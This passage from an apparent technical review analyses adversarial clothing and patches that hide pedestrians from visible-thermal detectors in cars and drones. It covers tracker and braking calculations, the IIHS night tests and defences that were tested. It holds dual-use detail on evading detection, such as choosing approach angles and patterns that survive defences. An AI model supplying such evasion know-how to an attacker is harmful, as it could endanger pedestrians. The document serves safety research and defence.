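The pattern made for early fusion hid 99.0 per cent of people from the mid-fusion ProbEn detector but only 11.2 per cent from the late-fusion one. The pattern made for late fusion hid 92.8 per cent from the early-fusion detector. This may be partly because a pattern can exploit the shared layers of an early-fusion network without fooling a detector that combines the two images later. A pattern that defeats the late-fusion detector has to affect the scores of its component detectors, which may be a more general weakness.

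But a detector labelled "late fusion" isn't necessarily resistant. The same early-fusion pattern hid 96.2 per cent of people from the other detector with that label, RPN late, which comes from the 2016 comparison by Liu and colleagues. Their "Late Fusion" network is a form of mid fusion. If Zhu and colleagues tested that version, both results are compatible with attacks being harder to transfer to detectors with separate outputs.

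For an attacker, the main advantage of the ensemble pattern is that it avoids complete failures, like those of the three fused-detector patterns against the YOLOv11 pair. On the four systems that were not used to optimise any of the patterns, the ensemble averaged 91.9 per cent, a modest gain over the 87.8 per cent averaged by the pattern made for late fusion.

Designers therefore can't rely on keeping the fusion method secret. The result is less conclusive for detectors in general, because two of the four unseen systems were about a decade old and the ensemble included separate detectors as well as all three kinds of fusion.

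### Why older attacks score low in the new tests

Zhu and colleagues also compared their clothing with three earlier attacks. The digital ASRs, in per cent, are far below what the original results might lead one to expect:

| Attack | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 31.4 | 37.2 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Layered coating | 26.2 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
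| Shared-shape patch | 25.4 | 27.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Optimised clothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

These figures and the original results can both be right. MAP and the shared-shape patch are flat, so they disappear from view when the person turns, and the new test includes every direction. The test also extends to 20 metres, while Wei and colleagues filmed their patch at 4 and 6 metres. A patch that works well up close and from the front will have a much lower average under these conditions.

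The main results for MAP and the layered coating also used a different measure, AP rather than ASR, and a different mid-fusion detector. Zhu and colleagues applied the earlier patterns according to the original papers and released code. If that means they didn't optimise the patterns again for the new detectors, they compared a white-box attack with three transferred ones. This could explain the layered coating's low scores. Viewing angle is a less likely cause, because the coating's designers had made it into a suit that works from several sides.

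The shared-shape patch is the only one of the three that the researchers also tested physically, and a simple calculation shows how much the viewing angle could matter there. Suppose the patch works only within 30 degrees of the front, which is one-sixth of a full circle, and people are otherwise missed as often as in ordinary clothing. If every direction is equally common, the average is

ASR = (front rate) / 6 + (ordinary miss rate) × 5/6

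For the visible YOLOv11 detector, the measured ASR was 21.0 per cent and the ordinary miss rate was 9.4 per cent, which implies an ASR of 79 per cent from the front. The same calculation gives 75 per cent for the thermal detector. Both frontal figures are estimates that assume the patch stops working abruptly at 30 degrees, which it may not. Still, a patch that hides someone walking towards the camera most of the time could produce a physical ASR of 21 or 22 per cent over the full circle.

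## Evidence from vehicles and drones

When Zhu and colleagues filmed people in clothing designed to fool both visible-light and thermal cameras, detectors missed them in 61 to 79 per cent of frames. But a car's braking depends on software that tracks objects over many frames, often with help from radar, and the car has only a limited distance to stop. A drone searching for people usually has more time, but each person covers far fewer pixels. Much of the public information about thermal cameras in vehicles comes from the companies that sell them.

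### Thermal cameras in production vehicles

For most of their history in cars, thermal cameras have only warned the driver. Honda's 2004 system marked pedestrians on a display and sounded an alert. A 2013 BMW system also primed the brakes, but the driver still had to press the pedal. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, says it has built more than a million automotive modules for driver warning systems over twenty years (FenderBender, *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches New Thermal Longwave Infared Camera at CES*, 2026).

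A car with a thermal warning system can also have a colour camera without combining the two in a fused detector. The thermal camera feeds a display, while the colour camera, usually with radar, controls the automatic brakes. Clothing that defeats the thermal detector prevents the warning but doesn't affect the brakes. A printed pattern that defeats the colour detector could prevent automatic braking while the person is still plainly visible on the thermal display.

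Some carmakers have started to connect thermal cameras to the brakes. Raytron (2025), a Chinese camera supplier, announced what it calls the world's first thermal automatic emergency braking (AEB), in the Zeekr 9X. Raytron claims on its website that its camera detects objects up to 300 metres away at night, compared with 100 to 150 metres for headlights. These supplier claims don't specify how the system combines the thermal output with the other sensors. The thermal camera adds a second chance to detect a pedestrian only if it can trigger braking without confirmation from the colour camera.

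Raytron's cameras also provide night vision in other Chinese models. The Auto Channel's *Geely Deploys Raytron's Automotive Thermal Camera on LEVC L380* (2025), a supplier's press release, describes an electric people carrier with a Raytron camera among its 28 sensors. Raytron also lists the BYD Yangwang U8L as a model that uses its cameras. TechInsights' *Chinese Automakers Adopt Raytron, Will Night Vision See Demand Growth?* (2026) reports their use in four recent car models and some autonomous trucks.

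ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports the supplier's claim that thermal imaging can give 5 to 8 seconds of advance warning on winding roads, with the Tank 500 as its example. At 60 km/h, that means detecting a person 83 to 133 metres ahead. A thermal camera needs a clear line of sight, so trees or buildings along a bend would often prevent such an early warning.

Detecting something warm at 300 metres is easier than recognising it as a person. Teledyne's newest automotive camera, Tura, has 640 × 512 pixels. On a sensor of that width with a 24-degree lens, a person 1.7 metres tall would appear about 8 pixels high at 300 metres. The person would reach 55 pixels, the minimum height in the "Reasonable" benchmark setting, at about 47 metres.

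森脇 (2026) reports in *自動車安全規格ASIL-B準拠、テレダインFLIRが熱画像カメラ「Tura」発表…CES 2026* that Teledyne has announced a partnership with the parts supplier Valeo to support automatic braking at night. Teledyne's Tura camera has no shutter, so it should avoid the brief freezes that affect many thermal cameras. Teledyne also says its cameras are in fully autonomous vehicles, but doesn't name the vehicles.

The company developed Tura to meet ASIL-B, one of four safety levels in the car industry's standard ISO 26262. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a sensor that stops sending images without raising an alarm. A camera can meet the standard and still accurately image a person whose clothing fools the detector.

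Few braking systems use thermal cameras. TechInsights' *Low-Light Pedestrian AEB, But Only One Night Vision A Possibility, TriEye SEDAR* (2025) reports that carmakers have shown little interest in night vision. They prefer to pair a windscreen camera with a sensor that measures distance and speed, usually radar, though lidar is now appearing for autonomous driving. Most evidence about automatic braking at night therefore comes from cars without thermal cameras.

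### Night-time braking tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has found that pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested whether more light or more conspicuous clothing would help. Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road in front of them.

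The dummy wore black clothing, a retroreflective jacket, black clothing with retroreflective strips on its limbs and joints, or white clothing. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so a driver sees it shine in the headlights. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed, in per cent, with low beams:

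| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
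| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The black clothing serves as a control for the strips. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by an average of 84 per cent for the dummy in black clothes, but didn't slow at all when strips were added. The same comparison can't show whether the strips affected the CR-V without added light, because the car didn't slow for the dummy in any of the four outfits.

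The strips resembled the pattern on road workers' clothing, which helps human drivers recognise a moving person, and nobody had optimised them to fool a detector. So clothing alone can keep a production car from braking, even when the wearer wants the driver to notice them. But the Forester hit the dummy only once in all its runs, so not all cars share this weakness.

IIHS could not explain why the strips caused problems. It doesn't say which sensors the cars use, so the results can't show whether radar helped or how a car with a thermal camera would have performed. Thermal cameras don't record reflected light from headlights, so the prediction from physics is that glare from the strips should not affect them. A system that requires a detection from the colour camera too could still fail.

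More light didn't always help either. The CR-V slowed by 95 per cent for a dummy in white clothing at 10 lux but by only 62 per cent at 20 lux. High beams did help when there was no street lighting and the dummy wore black, raising the average speed reduction from 0 to 40 per cent in the CR-V and from 30 to 68 per cent in the CX-5.

An average speed reduction of 50 per cent could mean that the car hit the dummy at half speed in every run, or that it stopped in half of the runs and hit the dummy at full speed in the rest. Overall, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent.

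Before this study, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, the second-highest named in the IIHS account, in the institute's ordinary night-time evaluation. The dummies in that evaluation wear black shirts and blue trousers. The car's good performance with that outfit was a poor guide to its performance with others, which gives reason to doubt that a standard braking test could measure resistance to an attack.

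### The American rule on pedestrian braking

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which would require automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). They must also brake for an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

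Later that year, NHTSA granted some of the industry's petitions against the rule and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but kept the main requirements (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month, pending a government review.

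On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030. The agency has only opened a public consultation, so the 2029 deadline still applies unless it adopts the change. Headlines, including NHTSA's own *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly present the delay as settled.

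In 2024, NHTSA described automatic braking as mature enough to require in all new cars. Its administrator now says the technology hasn't progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the carmakers' group calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous.

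FMVSS 127 sets performance requirements but lets carmakers choose the sensors. Teledyne markets Tura partly as a way to meet the night-time requirements, so a later deadline would weaken one reason to buy thermal cameras. Safety ratings may put pressure on carmakers instead. TechInsights expects China's car-rating programme to test automatic braking in low light from 2027. Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety* reports that NHTSA also plans to delay adding pedestrian braking to its US star ratings until 2027.

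### What a missed frame does to a track

Between the detector and the brakes there is normally a tracker, software that links detections in successive frames into one moving object. A tracker commonly waits for several detections before it confirms an object. Suppose it needs three in ten frames, and an attack makes the detector miss the person in each frame with probability q = 0.7. The detector then finds the person with probability p = 0.3. If the frames are independent, the chance of confirming a track is

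1 − (q¹⁰ + 10 · p · q⁹ + 45 · p² · q⁸) = 0.62

The three terms in brackets, 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, are the chances of exactly zero, one and two detections. They add up to 0.382, so an attack that hides the person in 70 per cent of frames prevents a track only 38 per cent of the time.

If all ten frames succeed or fail together, the chance of a track is just 30 per cent. The table shows how the two assumptions compare at other miss rates:

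| Chance of a miss in each frame | Track confirmed, independent frames | Track confirmed, all frames alike |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 30% |
| 90% | 7% | 10% |

The tracker is more likely to find the person when detections are independent, unless the attack is very strong. At a miss rate of 90 per cent, independent detections rarely reach the required three in ten, so the person is slightly more likely to be found if the detections are clustered.

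Real frames fall somewhere in between. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, during which a person's pose, clothing and background barely change. Sensor noise and small movements do vary and can push a score near the threshold to either side of it.

Viewing angle is a likely reason for misses to cluster. Suppose a pattern hides people in 95 per cent of frames from the front and 45 per cent from the side, and encounters are split equally between the two views. The average miss rate is again 70 per cent, but the tracker confirms only 1 per cent of the people seen from the front and 97 per cent of those seen from the side, or 49 per cent overall. An attacker who can choose the direction of approach can reduce the chance of being confirmed to 1 per cent.

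Zhu and colleagues' physical results don't show which case applies to their clothing, because they took only one frame per second from their videos. Every frame, in order, would be needed to measure how long each run of misses lasted and tell whether a tracker would have confirmed the wearers. The IIHS results suggest that misses can persist. If the CR-V and CX-5 had recognised the dummy with strips in a third of frames, at random, they would probably have slowed at least occasionally. Neither car slowed, although something other than the detector could have suppressed the braking.

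Designers can't simply make the tracker accept every weak detection, because requiring several detections helps prevent braking for nothing. If a false alarm appears in a given place in 1 per cent of frames, independently, it will appear in three or more of ten frames only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The rule helps much less when the cause is persistent, such as a warm hydrant or a shadow across the road. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade report on the proposed delay, describes an open investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking without an obstacle. In some cases the truck stopped completely in a travel lane.

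Once a track exists, the tracker usually predicts the person's position for a few frames even without new detections. A pattern that takes effect only after the system has confirmed a track therefore does less harm than one that works from the first frame. Someone who walks along an open pavement also gives the tracker more chances to confirm a track than someone who steps out from behind a parked van.

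### How much time the brakes leave

Whether a late track matters depends on the distance the car needs to stop:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between confirming the person and full braking, and a is the deceleration. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, a car at 40 km/h needs 13 metres to stop. At 72 km/h it needs 35 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

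Suppose a person steps out from behind a van 3 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 1.4 metres per second. They reach the path in 2.1 seconds. If the car would arrive there at the same moment, the time left for detection and tracking is the 2.1 seconds minus the time it takes to cover the stopping distance at full speed:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Car's distance when the person appears | Time to confirm a track | Frames at 30 per second |
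|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 13 m | 24 m | 0.95 s | 28 |
| 60 km/h | 26 m | 36 m | 0.60 s | 18 |
| 72 km/h | 35 m | 43 m | 0.39 s | 11 |

At 72 km/h, the tracker has time for about one ten-frame window. With a miss rate of 70 per cent, it has a 62 per cent chance of confirming the person in time if the frames are independent, and a 30 per cent chance if every frame gives the same result. At 40 km/h, it has time for two complete windows, which raises the chance to at least 85 per cent if the frames are independent. If every frame gives the same result, the extra frames don't help and the chance stays at 30 per cent. Slowing down where people may step out therefore gives some protection against an attack whose effect varies from frame to frame, but none against a pattern that works continuously.

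Braking reduces the impact speed even when the car can't stop in time. If the car starts braking a distance s too late, it hits the person at a speed of √(2as), where a is its deceleration. Braking half a second too late at 72 km/h makes s 10 metres and the impact speed about 46 km/h. A binary attack success rate does not distinguish this impact from one at 72 km/h, or from a delay so short that the car stops safely.

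The 300-metre range of thermal cameras is much longer than these stopping distances. Under the same assumptions, even a car at 120 km/h needs only 86 metres to stop. The extra range is useful for warning a human driver, who reacts more slowly than the software and may brake gently. For automatic braking in a town, distinguishing a person in dark clothing at 40 metres matters more than a longer range.

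### Radar and lidar

An attack on a visible-thermal detector doesn't directly change what the car's other sensors record. Whether those sensors protect a pedestrian depends on how the system responds when they detect something that the visible-thermal detector hasn't classified as a pedestrian.

Radar measures an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. It works in the dark, and clothing that misleads both cameras may make little difference to it. But a person reflects much less radar energy than a car. Someone crossing at right angles to the car's path also approaches it at almost the same speed as signs, kerbs and parked cars, and a system that braked for all of these would be unusable.

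A common design uses radar to measure distance and speed and a camera to identify the person. This effectively requires the sensors to agree, at least for pedestrians, so an attack that removes the camera's detection can prevent braking even when the radar data are correct.

Lidar gives a better outline. With beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 55 points at 50 metres. That is enough to show that something upright is in the road, even if no detector can classify it. A vehicle programmed to avoid any solid object in its path can brake without recognising the object as a person, which makes an attack on the cameras much less useful.

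This protection requires a separate route from the lidar to the brakes. If the lidar feeds only a learned fusion network, the network can discard correct lidar data. Cheng and colleagues found that patches affecting only the camera made camera-lidar detectors miss pedestrians. Weather can also remove the protection. Raytron points out that fog and dust scatter lidar's pulses, but thick fog weakens thermal imaging too, so a thermal camera isn't a dependable replacement in thick fog.

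### Testing a whole vehicle under attack

In a closed-loop test, the detector's output controls the vehicle, and the vehicle's movement changes the next images. Recorded video can't reproduce this. For example, if a car slows slightly after an uncertain detection, it has time to capture more frames, and the person may turn enough that the adversarial pattern stops working.

The tests of the layered coating, the shared-shape patch and the clothing with two kinds of surface all measured detection in recorded frames, so they don't show how likely a car with a tracker and radar would be to hit the wearer.

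Researchers could use the IIHS method, with few changes, to answer that question. They would repeat the same crossing with a dummy wearing ordinary clothing, a random pattern and an optimised pattern in turn, and record the speed at impact. They would also switch off one camera at a time to learn whether the second camera or the rest of the system made the difference. Testing at several speeds would show how much protection comes from extra time.

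Testing a thermal system also requires a heated dummy. A mannequin at air temperature has almost no thermal silhouette, so it resembles a person whose clothing blocks all their body heat. A fused detector that relies too much on heat might miss the mannequin but detect a real pedestrian. The test would then overstate the risk to ordinary people and be useless as a control for clothing designed to weaken a thermal silhouette.

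A lack of confirmed attacks in crash records would be weak evidence that none had happened. If a car fails to brake for someone in misleading clothing, its log may contain only a missing detection, which could also result from darkness or an ordinary software error. To attribute the failure to the clothing, an investigator would need the original images from both cameras and the detector's scores. Even these might not show that the failure was deliberate, since the reflective strips in the IIHS test show that clothing can defeat a braking system without anyone intending it.

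### People seen from a drone

Drone makers can buy visible and thermal cameras as a single unit. Police1's *Teledyne's Thermal by FLIR program expands with U.S. drone makers*, a manufacturer's press release, describes one that pairs a 640 × 512 thermal camera with a 64-megapixel colour camera for military and public-safety drones. It also describes a smaller indoor drone whose thermal camera has only 160 × 120 pixels. sUAS News' *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Boson SX8* (2026) announces a newer thermal module with 1280 × 1024 pixels, four times as many as the 640 × 512 camera.

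These are equipment specifications, and they don't measure how well a drone finds people. But resolution and altitude together determine how much of a person there is to detect. Take a camera with a 32-degree field of view that points straight down at someone whose shoulders are 0.5 metres wide and 0.3 metres deep. The table gives the person's size in pixels:

| Thermal sensor | From 50 metres | From 100 metres |
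|---|---|---|
| 160 × 120 | 3 × 2 | 1 × 1 |
| 640 × 512 | 11 × 7 | 6 × 3 |
| 1280 × 1024 | 22 × 13 | 11 × 7 |

At 100 metres, a person in the middle sensor's image takes up less space than the 8 × 8 pixels covered by one cell of a typical feature map. A detector can still respond to the warm spot, but it has no outline to distinguish a person from an animal or a sun-heated rock. The colour camera captures far more detail, with roughly fourteen times as many pixels across the image. A fused detector that shrinks the colour image to match the thermal one discards most of that detail.

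The viewing angle changes both the size and the shape of a person in the image. A camera 50 metres up is 71 metres from the person when it looks down at 45 degrees instead of vertically. Despite the greater distance, the person appears about 22 pixels tall and 8 wide on the middle sensor, because their height is visible from this angle. This silhouette is closer to those in street-level training data. From directly above, the camera records mainly a head and shoulders, so a detector trained on upright people may fail even without an attack. Clothing patterns optimised for side views would also occupy little of the image.

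Vibration blurs small targets more than large ones. An uncooled thermal sensor takes roughly 10 milliseconds to respond to a change, and unlike a colour camera, it can't use a shorter exposure in bright light. If the middle camera turns at 30 degrees per second, the image moves by about 6 pixels in that time, nearly the depth of a person seen from 50 metres. A stabilised mount reduces the blur, and a hovering drone has less of it than one flying in gusts.

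The visible and thermal images are easier to align from the air in one respect, because a person 50 metres away shifts by less than one pixel between cameras mounted 3 centimetres apart. Timing is the larger problem. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so a delay of that length between the cameras shifts the person by 11 pixels, their entire shoulder width. If the shift is across their shoulders, the person's bounding boxes in the two images don't overlap at all.

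Vehicles are much easier to detect from above. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 54 times the area of the person in this example, and at 50 metres it is about 100 pixels long and 40 wide on the middle sensor. CamoShift's strict success rate of 64 per cent on DroneVehicle and the physical results for CDUPatch therefore apply to objects large enough to carry a detailed patch and show a clear outline. They can't be used to estimate how often an attack would hide a person. A person might be easier to hide because the detector has so little evidence, or harder to hide with a pattern because it blurs into a few pixels.

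Tracking may also work differently from the air. Unlike a car that must brake within two seconds, a search drone can circle a suspected person or descend for a closer look. Changing the angle makes the frames less alike, which improves the odds of collecting enough detections if a pattern works only from some directions. But if the detector reports nothing on the first pass, nothing prompts the drone to return. An operator can avoid depending on that first detection by planning a second pass over the whole search area from another angle.

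## Defences that have been tested

Designers can defend a fused detector by training it differently, cleaning its input images or changing how it combines the cameras' data. Showing that a defence works is harder, because an attacker who knows about it can design around it. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that such adaptive attacks have broken most defences supported only by experiments, with adversarial training as an exception. A defence that stops an older attack may therefore still fail against one designed to defeat it.

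### Training with one image degraded

If a detector relies too heavily on one camera, an obvious remedy is to spoil that camera's image now and then during training. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, did this with both cameras, one at a time. With a probability of 30 per cent for each training pair, they picked one image and replaced every pixel value x with

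c · x + b

where c is a random number between 0 and 0.7 that reduces contrast, and b is a random brightness centred on mid-grey. With c = 0.1 and b = 120, a coat at 40 and a wall at 90 become 124 and 129, which are almost the same grey.

Training on degraded image pairs can make a detector worse on ordinary ones, so the researchers trained two copies of the network. The auxiliary copy receives the degraded pair and learns from the labels, while the base copy receives the original pair. An extra loss term penalises differences between their outputs, which pushes the auxiliary copy to respond to the degraded pair as the base copy responds to the original. After each training step, the base copy's weights move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the auxiliary copy's. The researchers keep only the base copy for use.

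Both copies also estimate the quality of each image at every position and weight its features accordingly. This weighting alone gave no protection. Under ordinary training, adding it raised the daytime miss rate without a thermal image from 54 to 61 per cent.

The tests used about 2,000 KAIST pairs, either intact or with one image reduced to zero contrast. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent for the same network under different training:

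| Training | Both, day | Both, night | Colour only, day | Colour only, night | Thermal only, day | Thermal only, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.9 | 7.4 | 61.1 | 93.4 | 37.7 | 11.7 |
| Degraded pairs | 19.3 | 8.6 | 41.5 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 10.2 |
| Two copies | 11.1 | 4.8 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Degraded pairs and two copies | 10.9 | 4.7 | 24.7 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 5.9 |

Over day and night combined, the full method had a miss rate of 8.63 per cent with both images, 31.35 per cent with colour alone and 16.63 per cent with thermal alone. The 55 per cent improvement in the abstract is the relative fall in the colour-only rate, from 70.72 to 31.35 per cent. Training two copies helped on intact pairs even without any degraded ones, so some of the benefit is unrelated to missing images.

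The trained detector still makes poor use of the colour image. Without the thermal image, it had miss rates of 25 per cent by day and 45 per cent at night, compared with 19 and 31 per cent on KAIST for the colour-only YOLOv5 detector in *Strip-Fusion*. The two networks differ in design, but a detector that loses its thermal image should ideally do no worse than one trained on colour alone.

Tian and colleagues also added strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 20, to the colour and thermal images separately. The miss rate rose only from 8.63 per cent to 8.86 per cent with noise in the colour image, and to 9.56 per cent with noise in the thermal image. They did not test any adversarial attacks.

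A detector that works well with blank or noisy images may still fail when an attacker chooses the perturbation. In the linear model of fusion, a blank image brings one camera's evidence close to zero and random noise moves it slightly in either direction, but an optimised perturbation can make it strongly negative.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* compares the effects of random noise and PGD attacks on KAIST's thermal images. The AP of an ordinarily trained YOLOv8 detector fell from 74.9 on clean images to 50.4 with random noise of standard deviation 6. It fell to between 7.2 and 10.2 under PGD attacks with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. If the noise was measured on the same brightness scale, the noise and the attacks changed the images by similar amounts.

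### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters the training images with attacks instead of noise. At each step, the designer attacks the current network, typically with PGD, and trains it on the altered images. The attack changes as the network does, so the network can't just learn to recognise one fixed pattern. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

The method proposed in the thermal study, KGAT, tries to reduce that price with some physics. A person's absolute brightness in a thermal image varies with the weather, but whether people look brighter or darker than other things varies less. For each training image, KGAT ranks the classes by average brightness, using the labelled regions for one ranking and the detector's predicted boxes for another. It then gives the image a weight of

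w = 1 − log(0.5 · ρ + 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rankings. KAIST contains essentially only people and background, so ρ is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is reversed. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.59 and 1.69. Images in which the predicted boxes get the order wrong therefore count almost three times as much. Another weight favours images containing brightness relations that are stable across the dataset.

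The table gives the AP of YOLOv8 on KAIST's thermal images. The PGD column covers three versions of the attack. MTD and SALC are existing adversarial training methods.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 50.4 | 7.2–10.2 |
| MTD | 51.5 | 34.4 | 41.7–45.9 |
| SALC | 62.0 | 49.8 | 50.5–51.1 |
| SALC with KGAT | 67.2 | 56.5 | 56.6–58.2 |

MTD made the detector much more resistant to PGD but less robust to random noise. According to the abstract, KGAT improves clean accuracy. For this detector, it did so only relative to other adversarial training, and clean AP was still 7.7 points lower than with ordinary training.

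The improvement carried over poorly to patches. When the learned insulation patches of Wei, Yu and Huang were applied to pedestrians in FLIR thermal images, YOLOv8 with KGAT still missed 65.6 per cent of them, compared with 71.4 per cent for SALC alone. PGD training prepares a network for small changes across the whole image, not for the large local change a patch makes. The argument for KGAT's stability also assumes that perturbations are too small to reverse the brightness order between a person and the background, but an insulating patch can do so.

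All of these tests used only thermal images. Training a visible-thermal detector only against thermal attacks could make it easier to fool with a printed pattern. Something similar happened with Wang, Wu and colleagues' camera-lidar detectors, which often became more vulnerable to attacks on the sensor that training had left unprotected.

### Cleaning images and masking patches

Some defences process the detector's input without changing the detector. JPEG compression discards fine detail, total variance minimisation smooths the image, and pixel masking blanks out some pixels. Bit squeezing rounds brightness to fewer levels.

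If bit squeezing reduces 256 levels to 16, an attack that shifts every pixel by two levels leaves about seven in eight pixels unchanged and moves the rest by a full step of 16. The average shift is still two levels, so in the linear model the attack is as strong on average as it was without squeezing. Rounding works better in flat areas, where many pixels are equally far from a rounding boundary. A bold printed pattern or a broad cool area survives all of these methods, because a method that removed it would also remove ordinary clothing from the image.

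Other methods search for the patch. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where detail is dense and unpredictable, and removes them. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and NAPGuard uses a detector trained to find patches that look natural. For thermal images, *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) proposes adding random patches to the training images and training the detector to find both people and patches. It reports that this works against patch attacks absent from training and improves precision even on images without an attack.

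Testing a defence against an unseen attack is a weaker test than using an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows that the defence searches for patches can optimise a pattern that lowers the detection scores for both the patch and the person.

Masking also removes whatever the patch covers. If a board hides a third of someone's body, the detector may still find the person after masking, but if the pattern covers a whole outfit, only the head, hands and shoes remain. In thermal images, a padded winter coat can look much like deliberate insulation, so a system that masks cool areas may also miss people who are dressed for the cold.

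### Results against attacks on both cameras

The 2026 paper on clothing that attacks visible-thermal detectors tested eight defences: adversarial training, the four cleaning methods above, Jedi, PAD and NAPGuard. They had some effect, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 70 per cent or higher.

The paper's main text gives only this minimum, so it doesn't show which defence worked best or how much each one worsened detection on ordinary images. The figure probably comes from the digital tests, because in the physical tests the clothing reached an ASR of only 61 to 64 per cent against the separate YOLOv11 detectors, even without a defence. If so, the best defence lowered an ASR of nearly 100 per cent by at most about 30 points.

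None of the eight defences was designed for visible-thermal pairs, and the main text doesn't describe adapting them, for example by checking a suspicious region against the other image before masking it. It also doesn't describe optimising the clothing again to defeat the defences. The defences might therefore perform even worse against an attacker who adapted to them, since that attacker could do at least as well by keeping the same clothing.

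The CamoShift paper tested three general-purpose defences with YOLOv8 on DroneVehicle. Two of them were feature denoising, which filters the network's internal feature maps, and input purification, which is meant to remove the perturbation before detection.

| Defence | Strict ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Adversarial training | 52.1% |
| Feature denoising | 73.3% |
| Input purification | 74.5% |

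Denoising and purification probably achieved little because CamoShift moves the vehicle within the thermal image without adding anything a filter could remove. Adversarial training did better, but the attack still worked more than half the time.

The test was also easier for the defences than it could have been. The undefended rate of 78.4 per cent comes from patterns optimised on another detector, COMO, and transferred to YOLOv8. Patterns optimised on YOLOv8 itself reached 88.9 per cent. The defences therefore appear to have been tested against a transferred attack, with no sign that the attacker adapted it to any of them. The researchers do not describe adapting the defences to two modalities, and the targets were vehicles seen from above, so the percentages are weak evidence for pedestrian detection.

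### Finding the inconsistent source among three

A system with several sensors can also compare their images. Yang and colleagues showed in experiments on KITTI that corrupting one of three inputs could defeat a detector, and they used such comparisons as the basis for a defence.

Each input passes through its own feature extractor. A small "odd-one-out" network then compares the three sets of features and produces four probabilities, one for each source being the altered one and one for all three being clean. Four fusion networks run in parallel. Three of them each leave out a different source, and the fourth uses everything. The detector adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

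output = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + p₀e₀

Here e₁ is the output of the network that leaves out source 1, and e₀ is the output of the network that uses all three sources. If the colour image is source 1 and p₁ is 0.95, 95 per cent of the weight goes to a result that the colour image can't affect. The other 5 per cent still depends on it, so an extreme enough colour feature could have some influence on the combined output.

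The researchers trained the odd-one-out and fusion networks on clean inputs and on inputs with one source attacked. They left the feature extractors as they were, which meant retraining only about 3 per cent of the parameters. The table gives the AP for pedestrians of medium difficulty:

| Defence | No attack | Colour attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
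| None | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's training, adapted | 64.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Learned weighting with robust training | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Odd-one-out | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

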